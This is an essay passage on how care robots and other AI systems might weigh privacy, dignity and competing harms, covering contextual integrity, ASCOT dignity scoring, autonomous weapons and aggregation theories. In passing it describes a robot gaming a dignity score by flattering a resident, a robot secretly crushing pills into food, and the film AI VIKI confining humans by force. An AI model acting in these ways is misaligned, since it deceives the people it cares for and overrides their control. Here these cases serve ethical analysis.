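Consent is often weak protection. Companies usually obtain it by describing how they will use people's data and asking them to accept. The philosopher Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that this wrongly assumes people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* recounts how a test version of a Roomba photographed a person on a toilet, and the picture later leaked. The photographs came from the homes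 of people who had volunteered to test the vacuum, but volunteering did not mean agreeing to have such a picture taken and leaked. Engadget's *Robot vacuums have a major privacy problem you should be aware of* describes a man who was trying to control his own DJI vacuum and gained access to about 7,000 others, whose owners could not have consented to this. DJI says it fixed the fault in February 2026. Clara's visitors have not accepted any terms either, and if she develops dementia, she may be unable to give or withdraw consent.

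Nissenbaum's alternative is contextual integrity, the view that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) treats a flow of information as acceptable only if it suits the setting and follows that setting's rules for passing information on. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005) gives the example of a doctor who may describe a patient's symptoms to other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but may not give them her name. To apply the theory to Clara, we have to ask who receives the picture, what it shows and on what terms they receive it. A picture of her on the bathroom floor may properly go to a nurse who is coming to help. Sending the same picture to an engineer training a vacuum cleaner breaks the norms of care, and adding another 10,000 users does not change that.

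The theory explains why the loss of privacy can differ so much when the amount of information is the same. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* calls it perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, although American state laws still mostly rely on notice and choice. Its weakness here is that homes have no settled norms for a remote technician wearing goggles. Designers can borrow norms from nursing or from housekeeping, but the two differ on who may enter a bathroom. Norms can also change because people get used to something they never approved of. If companies film bathrooms for long enough, filming may become normal, and a designer would then need some other reason to object to it.

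### Whether care already makes this trade

Nurses and families already trade privacy against safety. They help people wash, leave bathroom doors ajar and look in at night. If a nurse looks in every hour instead of every ten minutes, she accepts a slightly higher risk to the patient in return for more privacy, and an economist could calculate a price from her choice. BGR reports that supporters of household robots similarly argue that people give up some privacy whenever they let in a housekeeper or a plumber.

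This reply shows that privacy is not absolute, since nobody thinks a nurse should stay outside the bathroom after hearing a fall. But it does not show that others may add up the gains and losses on the patient's behalf. The nurse can ask Clara how far to leave the door open, and Clara can see when someone is looking in, and she benefits. The comparison with a plumber is weaker still, because a plumber does not normally record the visit. People may also be less guarded around a robot than around a visible wall camera. Shome and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are more comfortable with robots and expose themselves more willingly in front of them. If so, their behaviour around robots is poor evidence of what they would agree to on reflection.

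A number is easier to defend if Clara sets it, because it reflects her own decision and she can change it. She might let the robot film once her chance of a fall reaches 1 in 500 a day, which values her privacy at 0.2 ÷ 500 = 0.0004 units a day. The gift card experiment suggests that her answer will depend partly on whether the camera is on or off when the company asks her, so the designers still influence the value through the default.

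They also influence it through the list of actions. Suppose a pressure mat on the bathroom floor detects most falls without taking pictures, and averts 0.18 units per fall where the camera averts 0.2. The camera's advantage over the mat is only 0.02 ÷ 2,000 = 0.00001 units a day. If the mat doesn't reduce Clara's privacy, the robot will leave the camera off whenever the privacy she would lose to a day's filming is valued at more than that. At a value of 0.00005, for example, the robot would film her every day without the mat, but not with it.

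## Whether dignity can be counted

Many people would say that the technician who watched Clara in the bathroom violated her dignity as well as her privacy. Whether a robot can include dignity in its total depends on what the word means, and people use it in at least three ways.

### Price, standing and felt respect

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant contrasted dignity with price in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). If something has a price, something else of equal value can replace it, as another cup or a few dollars can replace a broken cup. Something has dignity if it is above all price and nothing can replace it. Kant thought that people have dignity because they can govern themselves by moral principles. If he is right, no number of clean kitchens equals Clara's dignity, so designers will not find one however good their surveys are.

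Kant also held that we must never treat people merely as means. Clara uses her nurse as a means of getting washed, but not merely as a means, because the nurse has agreed to the work and can refuse it. Dignity in this second sense is a standing that everyone has and that forbids others to treat them in certain ways. German constitutional law has a version of it called the "object formula", which prohibits reducing people to mere objects for achieving other people's goals (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Germany's constitutional court relied on the formula in 2006 when it struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners.

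Nurses and doctors often use "dignity" differently, to mean the experience of being treated with respect. *Validity and reliability of the Mandarin version of Patient Dignity Inventory* distinguishes absolute dignity, which everyone has, from relative dignity, which depends on how people treat one another. A carer who talks to Clara as if she were a child may damage her relative dignity, but he wrongs her because she still has her absolute dignity. Felt respect comes in degrees, and researchers already measure it.

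### A score for dignity in care

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit is an English questionnaire for people who need help with things like washing, meals and getting out. Netten, Burge and colleagues developed it as social care's equivalent of the quality-adjusted life year (*Outcomes of social care for adults*, 2012). It covers eight aspects of life: personal care, a clean home, food and drink, safety, social contact, occupation, control over daily life, and dignity. The researchers added dignity because care can be so intimate and continuous that the way carers give it becomes part of the recipient's life.

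Each aspect has four levels, and each level has a weight. These are the levels for dignity and personal care:

| Level | How the help and treatment she receives affects her view of herself | Weight | Personal care | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improves it | 0.847 | Clean and presented as she likes | 0.911 |
| 2 | Does not affect it | 0.637 | Adequately clean and presentable | 0.789 |
| 3 | Sometimes undermines it | 0.295 | Less than adequately clean or presentable | 0.265 |
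| 4 | Completely undermines it | 0.263 | Not at all clean or presentable | 0.195 |

The weights come from interviews with about 1,000 members of the public. Each person imagined a life with a given level of each aspect and picked the best and worst things about it, then the second-best and second-worst. Levels that people tended to pick as best received high weights. The scale runs from 0, for having no control over daily life, to 1, for having as much control as one wants. The researchers repeated the exercise with 458 people who used care equipment and found no substantive difference in preferences.

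To compare these lives with being dead, Netten and colleagues used answers from 117 people who had weighed ten years in a described situation against fewer years in an ideal one. The result was

score = 0.203 × (sum of the eight weights) − 0.466

where 1 is the ideal situation and 0 is as bad as being dead. The worst possible combination scores −0.171.

The formula fixes how large a gain in any other item on the list offsets a loss of dignity. The sum rises by 0.646 if Clara's personal care improves from level 3 to level 1, and drops by 0.584 if her dignity falls from level 1 to level 4. A service that gets her perfectly clean while completely undermining her view of herself therefore counts as an improvement. The fall in dignity lowers her score by 0.584 × 0.203 ≈ 0.119 for each year it lasts, so about eight and a half years of it count the same as losing one year of ideal life.

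The two lowest levels of dignity are only 0.032 apart. Making an adequately clean home as clean as Clara wants is worth 0.083, which more than offsets a change from treatment that sometimes undermines her to treatment that completely does. Few people would accept this trade if asked directly. When Netten and colleagues tested an early version of the question, they found too little difference in meaning between the two lowest answers, so the wording may partly explain the small gap.

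Doctors have a different instrument for seriously ill patients, the Patient Dignity Inventory. According to *Sex as a Predictor of Dignity-Related Distress Among Patients with Advanced Cancer*, the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov and colleagues developed it in 2008 for people who were dying. Patients rate 25 items, on matters such as symptoms, dependency and social support, from 1 (not a problem) to 5 (an overwhelming problem), so the total runs from 25 to 125. *Self-Reported Dignity among People Admitted to Psychiatric Wards* treats a higher total as a greater loss of dignity.

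The total can be misleading. A patient with one overwhelming problem and no others scores 29, while a patient with five slight problems scores 30. A robot that prioritised the highest total would attend to the second patient first. A clinician who reads the individual answers would not make this mistake. *The Validation of the Chinese (Cantonese) Version of the Patient Dignity Inventory* (Natarajan, Lo and colleagues, 2023) describes the inventory as a way for clinicians to identify the sources of a patient's distress.

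### What a care robot could do with the score

A care robot could ask Clara the dignity question every few weeks and use her answers to improve how it helps her. If she says that its help sometimes undermines how she feels about herself, the robot could start knocking and waiting for an answer, or let her wash her own face even though this takes longer, and then ask again. A company could also compare the answers of hundreds of residents before and after a software update. This comparison is close to the toolkit's original purpose, which was the economic evaluation of long-term care, according to *Use of the adult social care outcomes toolkit (ASCOT) in research studies*.

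The score is less suitable for guiding a robot's treatment of one person. When Netten and colleagues interviewed people a second time, the reliability of the overall score was 0.68, although they had wanted more than 0.8. Some of the differences may have been real changes, because the second interview came 74 days after the first on average, instead of about 21. But a slight fall in Clara's score from one month to the next would not show whether the robot had done something wrong.

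A robot cannot infer from Clara's clean clothes and regular meals that she feels respected. *Validity and reliability of the Norwegian Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit* reports that, in nursing homes and sheltered housing, answers about dignity were at best weakly related to answers about the other seven aspects. It also notes that the dignity question is demanding for residents and that observers' ratings of dignity may be more subjective than their other ratings. For people with dementia, *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer* describes a version in which someone who knows the person well answers instead. A daughter who visits on Sundays may do this well, but she doesn't see how the robot behaves when she isn't there.

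People also get used to bad treatment, as they do to being watched, and may then sincerely say it does not affect them. Netten and colleagues expected this adaptation to influence the answers and were unsure whether a measure should correct for it.

Another problem is that a robot trying to maximise the score can raise Clara's answer without treating her any better. It might compliment her all day while ignoring what she asks for. It might also do things she never finds out about, as the technician did. She would then give high answers that accurately reported how she felt.

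### When the wrong lies in the decision

Suppose Clara does not want to take a pill. One robot explains what it is for, and she agrees to take it. Another crushes it into her porridge without telling her, and she never finds out. The dose and its effect on her health are the same either way. A score based on her health and feelings is therefore the same in both cases, but the second robot has bypassed her judgement and treated her as a body to be medicated.

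A consequentialist can reply that the two outcomes differ, since one of them contains a deception. Designers could give each deception a score of −10, for example. This rules out the deception in the porridge case if the pill does less than 10 units of good, but it also makes the robot minimise deceptions overall. If deceiving Clara would stop two other robots from deceiving their patients, the total is −10 instead of −20, so the robot deceives her. Someone who thinks Clara's dignity forbids the robot to trick her will not accept that it may trick her to prevent other deceptions. They object to what the robot does to Clara, and a larger penalty does not answer that objection. At −1,000 per deception, the totals are −1,000 and −2,000, so the robot still deceives her.

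This is why dignity as a standing is hard to add up. It limits how one person may treat another. We can count how often people break that limit, but minimising the count would mean breaking the limit whenever doing so lowers the total.

### Autonomous weapons

The same disagreement arises over weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision about each attack. Suppose a commander expects a strike by soldiers to kill ten civilians and a strike by an autonomous weapon to kill six. Under a rule that minimises deaths, the commander would use the autonomous weapon. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, considered this kind of case in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that even if such weapons complied with the laws of war and saved lives overall, we would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide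 whom to kill.

In later work Heyns argued that letting a machine decide to kill is wrong because it reduces people to targets. The machine's designers decide in advance what kind of target it will attack, and nobody considers whether this particular person might be spared. A soldier may notice that a man is terrified or about to surrender, and take pity on him. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) that killing can be legitimate only if whoever decides to kill recognises the value of the life and has reasons for taking it. In his view a machine cannot do this, so the killing is arbitrary even if a human would have chosen the same target.

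Designers could try to count dignity by adding a penalty for each person a machine kills. If the penalty equals half a death, the autonomous strike scores 6 × 1.5 = 9, which is still better than the soldiers' 10. If it equals 0.7 of a death, the autonomous strike scores 10.2, which is worse. But Heyns and Asaro think nobody should delegate the decision to a machine, whatever the totals, so a penalty of any size would not capture their objection.

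The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity any more than other weapons do. A civilian under bombardment feels the same fear and dies the same death whether or not a human pilot released the bomb. The pilot may also know nothing about the people below. If a killing violates dignity whenever nobody has considered the victim as an individual, much ordinary artillery fire violates it too. Human soldiers can be worse than indifferent, since they sometimes kill out of hatred or humiliate their prisoners.

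A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and also condemn artillery fired blindly into a town. That is consistent but makes the argument less useful as a case against autonomous weapons in particular. The four additional civilians are a harder problem. They die if the commander uses soldiers so that a human makes the decision, and they might well have preferred the machine. A decision procedure that makes them more likely to die does not obviously protect their dignity better.

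Amanda Sharkey (2019) thinks the dignity argument has force but advises campaigners not to rely on it alone. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, she notes that dignity has many meanings and that the same complaint applies to other weapons. Other objections do not depend on dignity, such as the difficulty of programming a machine to tell a civilian from a fighter. Her advice seems right, but if the machine really would kill fewer civilians, the objection about telling them apart loses most of its force, and the case against the weapon depends more on dignity.

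Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The UN Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's next review conference is due in November 2026, and a group of government experts is working on elements of a possible agreement, which it must adopt by consensus. The group's drafts have concentrated on human judgement and control over the use of force, a requirement that states can support without agreeing on what dignity is.

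### Scoring risks to fundamental rights

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some companies and public bodies to assess risks to fundamental rights, including dignity, as well as risks to health and safety. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Providers of systems it classes as "high-risk" must identify the risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Some organisations that use these systems must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who might be affected, what harm they could suffer and how people will supervise the system.

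The Act provides for metrics and thresholds in testing, but it does not require a single score for all of this. A common method in risk management is to rate probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply them. Suppose a care company rates the risk of its robot entering a room without knocking at 4 for probability and 2 for severity, which gives 8, and the risk of it physically restraining a resident at 1 and 5, which gives 5. Entering without knocking then ranks as the greater risk. If the company labels its highest level of severity 10 instead of 5, restraint scores 10 and becomes the greater risk, even though the order of the levels has not changed. As in the umbrella example, multiplication requires more than a ranking of outcomes.

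For physical harm, researchers can improve on such ratings by studying injuries. Grozdanovski and De Cooman (2023), in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, argue that earlier European risk regulation, in areas such as health and the environment, dealt with physical threats that scientists can measure, whereas the Commission's original proposal for the Act dealt with violations of rights, which are difficult to quantify.

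Orwat and colleagues object to quantifying violations of rights because there is no common unit for severity. A regulator cannot say how many restrictions of free speech are as serious as one act of discrimination. They also object that a sliding scale suggests people can lose a right by degrees. Setting an acceptable level of violation also differs from setting a safe dose of a chemical, because no experiment shows where the violation of a right begins to matter. If a system wrongly rejects 1% of 10,000 applicants on discriminatory grounds, a regulator who accepts that error rate has accepted discrimination against 100 people.

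European courts weigh most rights against other aims by asking whether the aim of a measure is legitimate, whether the measure is necessary, whether a less intrusive one would work, and whether the essence of the right survives. A court could reject the camera in Clara's bathroom because a pressure mat would detect most falls, without assigning a value to a day of filming. Orwat and colleagues add that human dignity should not enter this balancing at all.

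These objections apply more strongly to measuring severity than to estimating probability. A company can and should count how often its robots restrain residents, because otherwise it might not notice if the number doubled. But the count does not show how many restraints are acceptable or how bad each one is. Orwat and colleagues themselves warn that risks nobody quantifies may be ignored, which is the main argument for putting a number on dignity despite these difficulties.

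### Whether leaving dignity out gives it a weight of zero

If a robot chooses by adding up scores, leaving dignity unscored has the same effect as scoring it at zero, so the robot will give up any amount of dignity for a slightly cleaner kitchen. A defender of the utilitarian rule can say that scoring Clara's dignity, even inaccurately, protects her better than leaving it out.

Designers have another option, which is to treat dignity as a constraint and remove certain actions before the robot compares totals. Suppose that one morning Clara refuses to be washed. The robot can leave her less than adequately clean but respected, or wash her by force. Using the toolkit's weights for these two aspects of her life, the totals are:

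| Action | Personal care | Dignity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect her refusal | 0.265 | 0.847 | 1.112 |
| Wash her by force | 0.911 | 0.263 | 1.174 |

The robot washes her by force, even though dignity has a substantial weight in the sum. (The toolkit's levels describe someone's life in general, so applying them to a single morning is a simplification.) If the designers prohibit the robot from washing anyone who refuses, it leaves her alone. Leaving dignity out of the sum therefore does not have to mean giving it a weight of zero, because it can still affect what the robot does through a prohibition.

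The reply is right about choices that the constraint leaves open. Suppose that on another day Clara agrees to a wash. A brisk wash gets her as clean as she likes but sometimes makes her feel worse about herself. A patient wash gets her adequately clean and doesn't affect how she feels about herself. The constraint permits both. If the sum counts only personal care, the brisk wash scores higher, by 0.911 to 0.789. If it also counts how respected she feels, the patient wash scores higher, by 1.426 to 1.206. Designers can use a constraint to exclude treatment that Clara's standing rules out, and a weight for how respected she feels within those limits.

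The constraint is difficult to write. An engineer cannot program "never treat Clara merely as a means", and Orwat and colleagues find that nobody has yet worked out the concept of dignity in enough detail to give designers criteria. Designers would have to settle for prohibiting specific acts, such as washing someone who has refused or hiding pills in her food. These rules will miss some cases and may be too strict in others, for instance if Clara has dementia and will develop an infection unless someone washes her.

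The robot will also be uncertain whether an action breaks the rule. It may have misheard Clara, or she may have been joking when she said no. If it avoids every action with any chance of violating her dignity, it can hardly help her. If it accepts a 1% chance each time and makes 200 such decisions a day, it could break the rule twice a day on average. The designers have avoided assigning a numerical value to Clara's dignity, but they still have to choose how much risk of violating it the robot will accept.

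## Why a larger total may fail to justify harm to one person

On the wet pavement, the delivery robot swerved into Ben's path because that lowered the total expected loss from 24 to 20. Swerving cut Ana's expected loss from 20 to 0 and raised Ben's from 4 to 20. Ben gains nothing, and he might ask why Ana's gain is a reason to put him in greater danger. A utilitarian answers that a larger good outweighs a smaller one, whoever receives it. Many philosophers think this answer is mistaken, but they disagree about why.

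### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The classic utilitarians hardly defended adding at all. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham simply told his readers to sum up the good and bad for each person. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, tried to fill the gap with a theorem. In the version Greaves gives, it has three premises:

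- For each person, how good one risky prospect is compared with another follows the conditions of expected utility theory.
- How good prospects are overall follows the same conditions.
- If a prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall value of an outcome is a sum of the individuals' utilities, each multiplied by a positive weight.

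A small case shows why. Suppose Ana and Ben are trapped in a burning building and a rescue robot has two plans. Under the first plan, there is a 50% chance that both live and a 50% chance that both die. Under the second, exactly one of them lives, and each has an equal chance of being that person. If each cares only about surviving, the plans are equally good for Ana and equally good for Ben, so by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the second premise, the value of each plan is the average of its outcomes. Writing W for overall value, we get

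½W(both live) + ½W(both die) = ½W(only Ana lives) + ½W(only Ben lives)

If W(both die) is 0, the value of saving both Ana and Ben is the sum of the values of saving each: W(both live) = W(only Ana lives) + W(only Ben lives).

The theorem does not make Ana and Ben count equally. Someone who gave Ana's life twice the weight of Ben's could accept all three premises, which is why Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls the resulting rules "weighted utilitarian". Equal counting needs a further premise, which Harsanyi supplies in a separate argument that Mongin (1994) lists among Harsanyi's three main arguments for utilitarianism. Harsanyi imagines a rational person choosing as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Her expected utility is then the average of everyone's utilities. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device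 but thought people in this position would choose maximin.

The economist Amartya Sen and Weymark object that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose Clara thinks ten more years of life for certain would be as good as an even chance of thirty years or immediate death. If immediate death has a utility of zero, ten years has half the utility of thirty. But perhaps ten years contains only a third as much well-being, and Clara rates it higher because she is cautious about risk. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no numerical meaning precise enough for Harsanyi to get wrong, so the dispute is largely about words.

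Other objections challenge the premises. The robot's first plan guarantees that Ana and Ben share the same fate, while the second guarantees that one dies and the other lives. Someone who values equality may prefer the first plan even though neither Ana nor Ben has any reason to, and will then reject the third premise. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second premise in 1967. Suppose there is one dose of a drug, and giving it to Ana is exactly as good as giving it to Ben. The second premise then implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the drug to Ana outright, even though the coin toss gives Ben a chance of getting it.

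A designer who rejects adding therefore has to say which premise is false. This is a difficulty because robot planners usually rely on the second premise.

### The separateness of persons

Clara may sensibly have a tooth out today to avoid weeks of toothache, because she will feel both the pain and the relief. Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism extends this way of choosing to a whole society, as though its members were a single person, and so fails to take the distinction between persons seriously. Robert Nozick made the related point in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no larger being suffers Ben's loss and then enjoys Ana's gain. Ben has only his own life, so no gain to Ana makes up for his loss.

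A utilitarian can agree that nobody enjoys the total and that Ben is worse off. She claims only that the outcome with the smaller total loss is better, and she has counted Ben's loss in full. Harsanyi's theorem also starts from what is good for each person separately. But its second premise requires a group's ranking to have the same structure as one rational person's ranking, and Rawls distrusted this step. His objection means that a utilitarian has to defend the premise, though it does not prove the premise false.

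*Digital Optimization, Utilitarianism, and AI*, a chapter of Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's 2022 book, uses the film *I, Robot* (2004) to apply the objection to software that optimises. In the film, a central computer called VIKI controls America's household robots. VIKI concludes that people will destroy themselves through war and pollution, and has the robots confine them to their homes by force. It explains that some humans must be sacrificed to protect humanity.

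Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that changing what VIKI maximises would not help. A machine that maximised profit or the preservation of nature would make the same mistake, because it would still offset one person's loss with gains elsewhere. They propose a "principle of non-comparability", on which one person's advantage cannot outweigh another's disadvantage. For example, doctors must do everything they can to save a badly injured young motorcyclist, even if his organs could save several other patients. A judge may not convict an innocent man to deter many crimes. Nobody may move into another person's home against his will, however much they need it.

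Taken literally, the principle is too strong. It would forbid an ambulance from delaying a driver for ten seconds to reach a dying man, since the driver loses and somebody else gains. The examples support a narrower principle, because in each of them someone would take away something the victim has a special claim to, such as his body, his freedom or his home.

The organ case also differs from an ordinary shortage. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug that can save either the motorcyclist or five other patients who each need a fifth of it. If the doctors treat the five, the motorcyclist dies, but they don't need him to die. Their plan would work just as well if he unexpectedly recovered, whereas in the organ case his recovery would ruin it. If his organs would save five people, the totals are the same in both cases, so a rule based only on totals gives the same answer in both.

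A utilitarian can say that people would stop going to hospitals that let patients die for their organs, so the practice would cause more deaths than it prevented. That is probably true of any hospital whose patients found out. But this argument, like the utilitarian case against the technician who watched Clara, makes the wrongness of the act depend on how likely it is to be discovered.

### Grau's utilitarian robots

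Grau (2010), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, discusses the same film and reaches a more qualified conclusion. He points out that the film gives no reason to doubt VIKI's predictions. He also says that it never shows the robots killing anyone during their takeover, although they seem to injure some people seriously. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, by contrast, describe the robots as shooting those who resist. With a real machine, a mistake in the calculation would be the first thing to suspect, but if VIKI is right about the future, viewers who are horrified must be objecting to something else.

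Grau separates objections about the person who acts from objections about the people affected. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. Williams thought that if the man first has to work out whether morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many". He believed that utilitarianism alienates people from the commitments that make up their lives. Grau thinks this objection has little force against a robot, because a robot need not have such commitments. He also suggests that it might be immoral to give a robot a life of its own and then require it to sacrifice that life to utilitarian calculation.

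The separateness of persons is an objection about the people affected, whom designers cannot redesign. Grau concludes that robots should not treat humans according to utilitarian rules, but that such rules may suit robots dealing with other robots. If robots have no individual identity, sacrificing one to save two ignores no important boundary between them. Grau extends this to robots that can feel but lack a strong sense of self. He compares them to animals, citing a view that Nozick discussed but did not fully accept, that we may trade off the interests of animals, but not of people, for a greater total. The philosopher Frances Kamm doubts that such trade-offs are acceptable even for animals, since it seems wrong to make one animal suffer terribly to relieve many others slightly.

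For present robots, the harder problem is that choosing between machines usually affects people too. Suppose a flood threatens three robots and the fleet's controller can save either Clara's care robot or two parcel robots. Saving the parcel robots loses less machinery but leaves Clara without help. A rule that minimises the loss of robots can therefore deprive one person of care so that other people get their parcels.

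In another scene from the film, a robot makes a calculation that is easier to defend. It rescues the detective Del Spooner from drowning instead of a young girl, because he has a 45% chance of survival and she has 11%. Grau considers whether the robot should have saved the girl because she had a longer future ahead of her. Her future would have had to count for more than four times as much as Spooner's, since 0.45 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 4.1. Grau thinks Spooner's objection is that the robot calculated at all. But the robot took nothing from the girl and did not use her to save Spooner, so its choice has little in common with VIKI's.

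### Whether the numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that the owner of the scarce drug has to save the five, even though the drug shortage looks like an easy case for adding up harms. Every harm in it is a death, and treating the five uses nobody as a means.

Taurek argues that the owner could permissibly give the whole dose to the sixth person, David, if he were her friend. But liking him could not cancel a duty to the other five. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers, for example, could not give it to a friend from another country instead. So if the owner may save David because she likes him, she never had a duty to save the five.

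Taurek next supposes that the drug belongs to David. When someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he asks, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five could say the same about theirs. Taurek argues that nobody suffers five deaths, just as many people's minor headaches don't add up to a migraine for anyone. When choosing between strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, takes Taurek's position to apply even with one person on one side and ten billion on the other.

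Taurek assumes that whatever David may do for himself, others may do for him. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers that David's permission to save himself applies only to David. He may keep the drug because he would die without it, but a stranger who owns it would lose nothing by treating the five. Parfit adds that most people think a man may keep his own arm rather than give it up to save a stranger's life. On Taurek's assumption, a rescuer could then save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, even though she would lose nothing by saving the life.

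Parfit also defends adding up suffering across different people. Clara may suffer more in total from fifty headaches than from one migraine. If fifty people have one headache each, they suffer about as much in total as Clara does from her fifty, in the same sense of "total". Someone who objects that one person must feel the whole sum could equally insist that she feel it all at one moment, and then a year of pain would be no worse than a second of it.

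This shows that sums across people make sense, but not that they can justify a loss to the person who bears it, which was David's question.

Kamm and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon have defended counting in a way that does not rely on a sum. Suppose a robot can save either David or Eva, and tosses a coin. Now put Faye next to Eva, so that the robot can save either both women or David. If it still tosses the coin, it acts just as it would have without Faye there. Faye can complain on her own behalf that her life made no difference. A follower of Taurek can reply that the coin gives her the same 50% chance as everyone else. But she would have had that chance even if nobody had noticed her, so the reply does not really answer her complaint.

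Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that Taurek's view also leads to inconsistent choices. But someone who counts lives need not save the larger group every time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to treat David or the five saves three people on average, two fewer than treating the five. With groups of 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, a coin toss saves on average only half a person fewer than choosing the larger group. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* allows that in a case like this the value of giving everyone an equal chance may outweigh that of saving one more person.

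### One man's agony against many viewers' pleasure

In Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The station is showing a World Cup match with an hour left to play, and his colleagues can free him only by taking the channel off the air for fifteen minutes. If they wait, his injuries will get no worse, but the shocks will continue.

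If an hour of shocks counts as 1,000 units of harm and missing fifteen minutes of football costs each viewer 0.001 units, a utilitarian rule requires freeing Jones at once when there are half a million viewers, but leaving him there until the match ends when there are two million. The philosopher Hart adds that full aggregation has this kind of result even if the many people would suffer only fleeting itches.

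Scanlon thinks Jones's colleagues must free him however many people are watching. In his theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person objects only on his own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony. No viewer has an objection nearly as strong, and the viewers may not combine their objections.

The drug, organ and transmitter cases test different objections to the total:

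| Case | What others gain | Is each gain trivial beside the one person's loss? | Does the plan need the one person to suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the drug to the five | Their lives | No | No |
| Letting the motorcyclist die for his organs | Their lives | No | Yes |
| Leaving Jones until the match ends | Fifteen minutes of football | Yes | No |

Someone who objects only to adding up trivial harms will free Jones and treat the five, but needs another reason to spare the motorcyclist. An objection to using people as means protects the motorcyclist but not Jones, whose suffering contributes nothing to the broadcast. Only Taurek's arguments count against adding up harms in all three cases, and they are the least convincing of the three objections. The separateness of persons can support any of these objections, depending on how strictly we read it. If it means that a gain to one person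 never justifies a loss to another, it forbids even delaying a driver to let an ambulance through.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross's 1997 paper *Comparing Harms* defends adding up even trivial harms. He argues that one death is less bad than some large number of people each losing a hand, which is less bad than a larger number of broken wrists, and so on through sprains down to mild headaches. If every step is right, and "worse than" is transitive, enough headaches are worse than a death. Under the American transport values, 334 minor injuries likewise outweigh one death.

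Norcross's opponents can deny one of the steps, but they must then accept that, at that step, no number of the slightly smaller harms could outweigh a single larger one. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, notes that this would have to hold even for two harms that are almost indistinguishable. Norcross also pointed out that people accept speed limits high enough to cause deaths for the sake of convenience. That comparison is weaker, because a speed limit imposes a small risk on everyone in advance, while Jones is already getting the shocks.

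Parfit suspects that people who refuse to add small harms are often trying to help whoever is worst off. Such people might save one person from blindness rather than any number of healthy people from arthritis. Parfit then changes the case so that the one person already has arthritis and the others are already blind. Blindness is still much the greater harm, but without help the one person would end up no worse off than each of the others. Many people who would save the one person in the first case will hesitate in the second. If they do, their real principle was to give priority to the worst off.

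This probably explains some of the intuitions, but not all. Parfit thinks past suffering counts when we decide who is worst off. If every viewer had endured the same shocks a year earlier, Jones would be no worse off than they are over his life as a whole, but leaving him there for the sake of the football would still seem wrong.

### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is the view that smaller harms may be added up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Mann (2026), in the summary of a doctoral thesis that defends this view, places it between adding up all harms and adding up none.

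Kamm gave an early version of this argument in the 1990s. Suppose a robot can save only one of two people, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives, and calls this idea the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) connects it with a later rule from the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve.

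In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) tries to explain why many people would save a large group from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would not let anyone die to prevent very minor harms. Under his rule, everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A claim is stronger the more help would benefit the person, and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. A robot following this rule should satisfy the largest sum of relevant claims.

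Voorhoeve judges whether a claim is strong enough by what each person may prefer for herself. In Hart's example from *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, it would be wrong to save one's own finger rather than another person's life, so on Voorhoeve's account a lost finger is irrelevant to a death. If one may keep one's legs rather than save a stranger's life, lost legs are relevant. Voorhoeve's test uses the personal point of view that Taurek emphasised, but the number of people still matters when the harms are comparable.

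If small claims each carry some weight, enough of them will eventually outweigh a stronger claim. Treating them as irrelevant prevents this, because they then add nothing when the stronger claim is present, although they may count fully in another choice.

### A cycle that no score can represent

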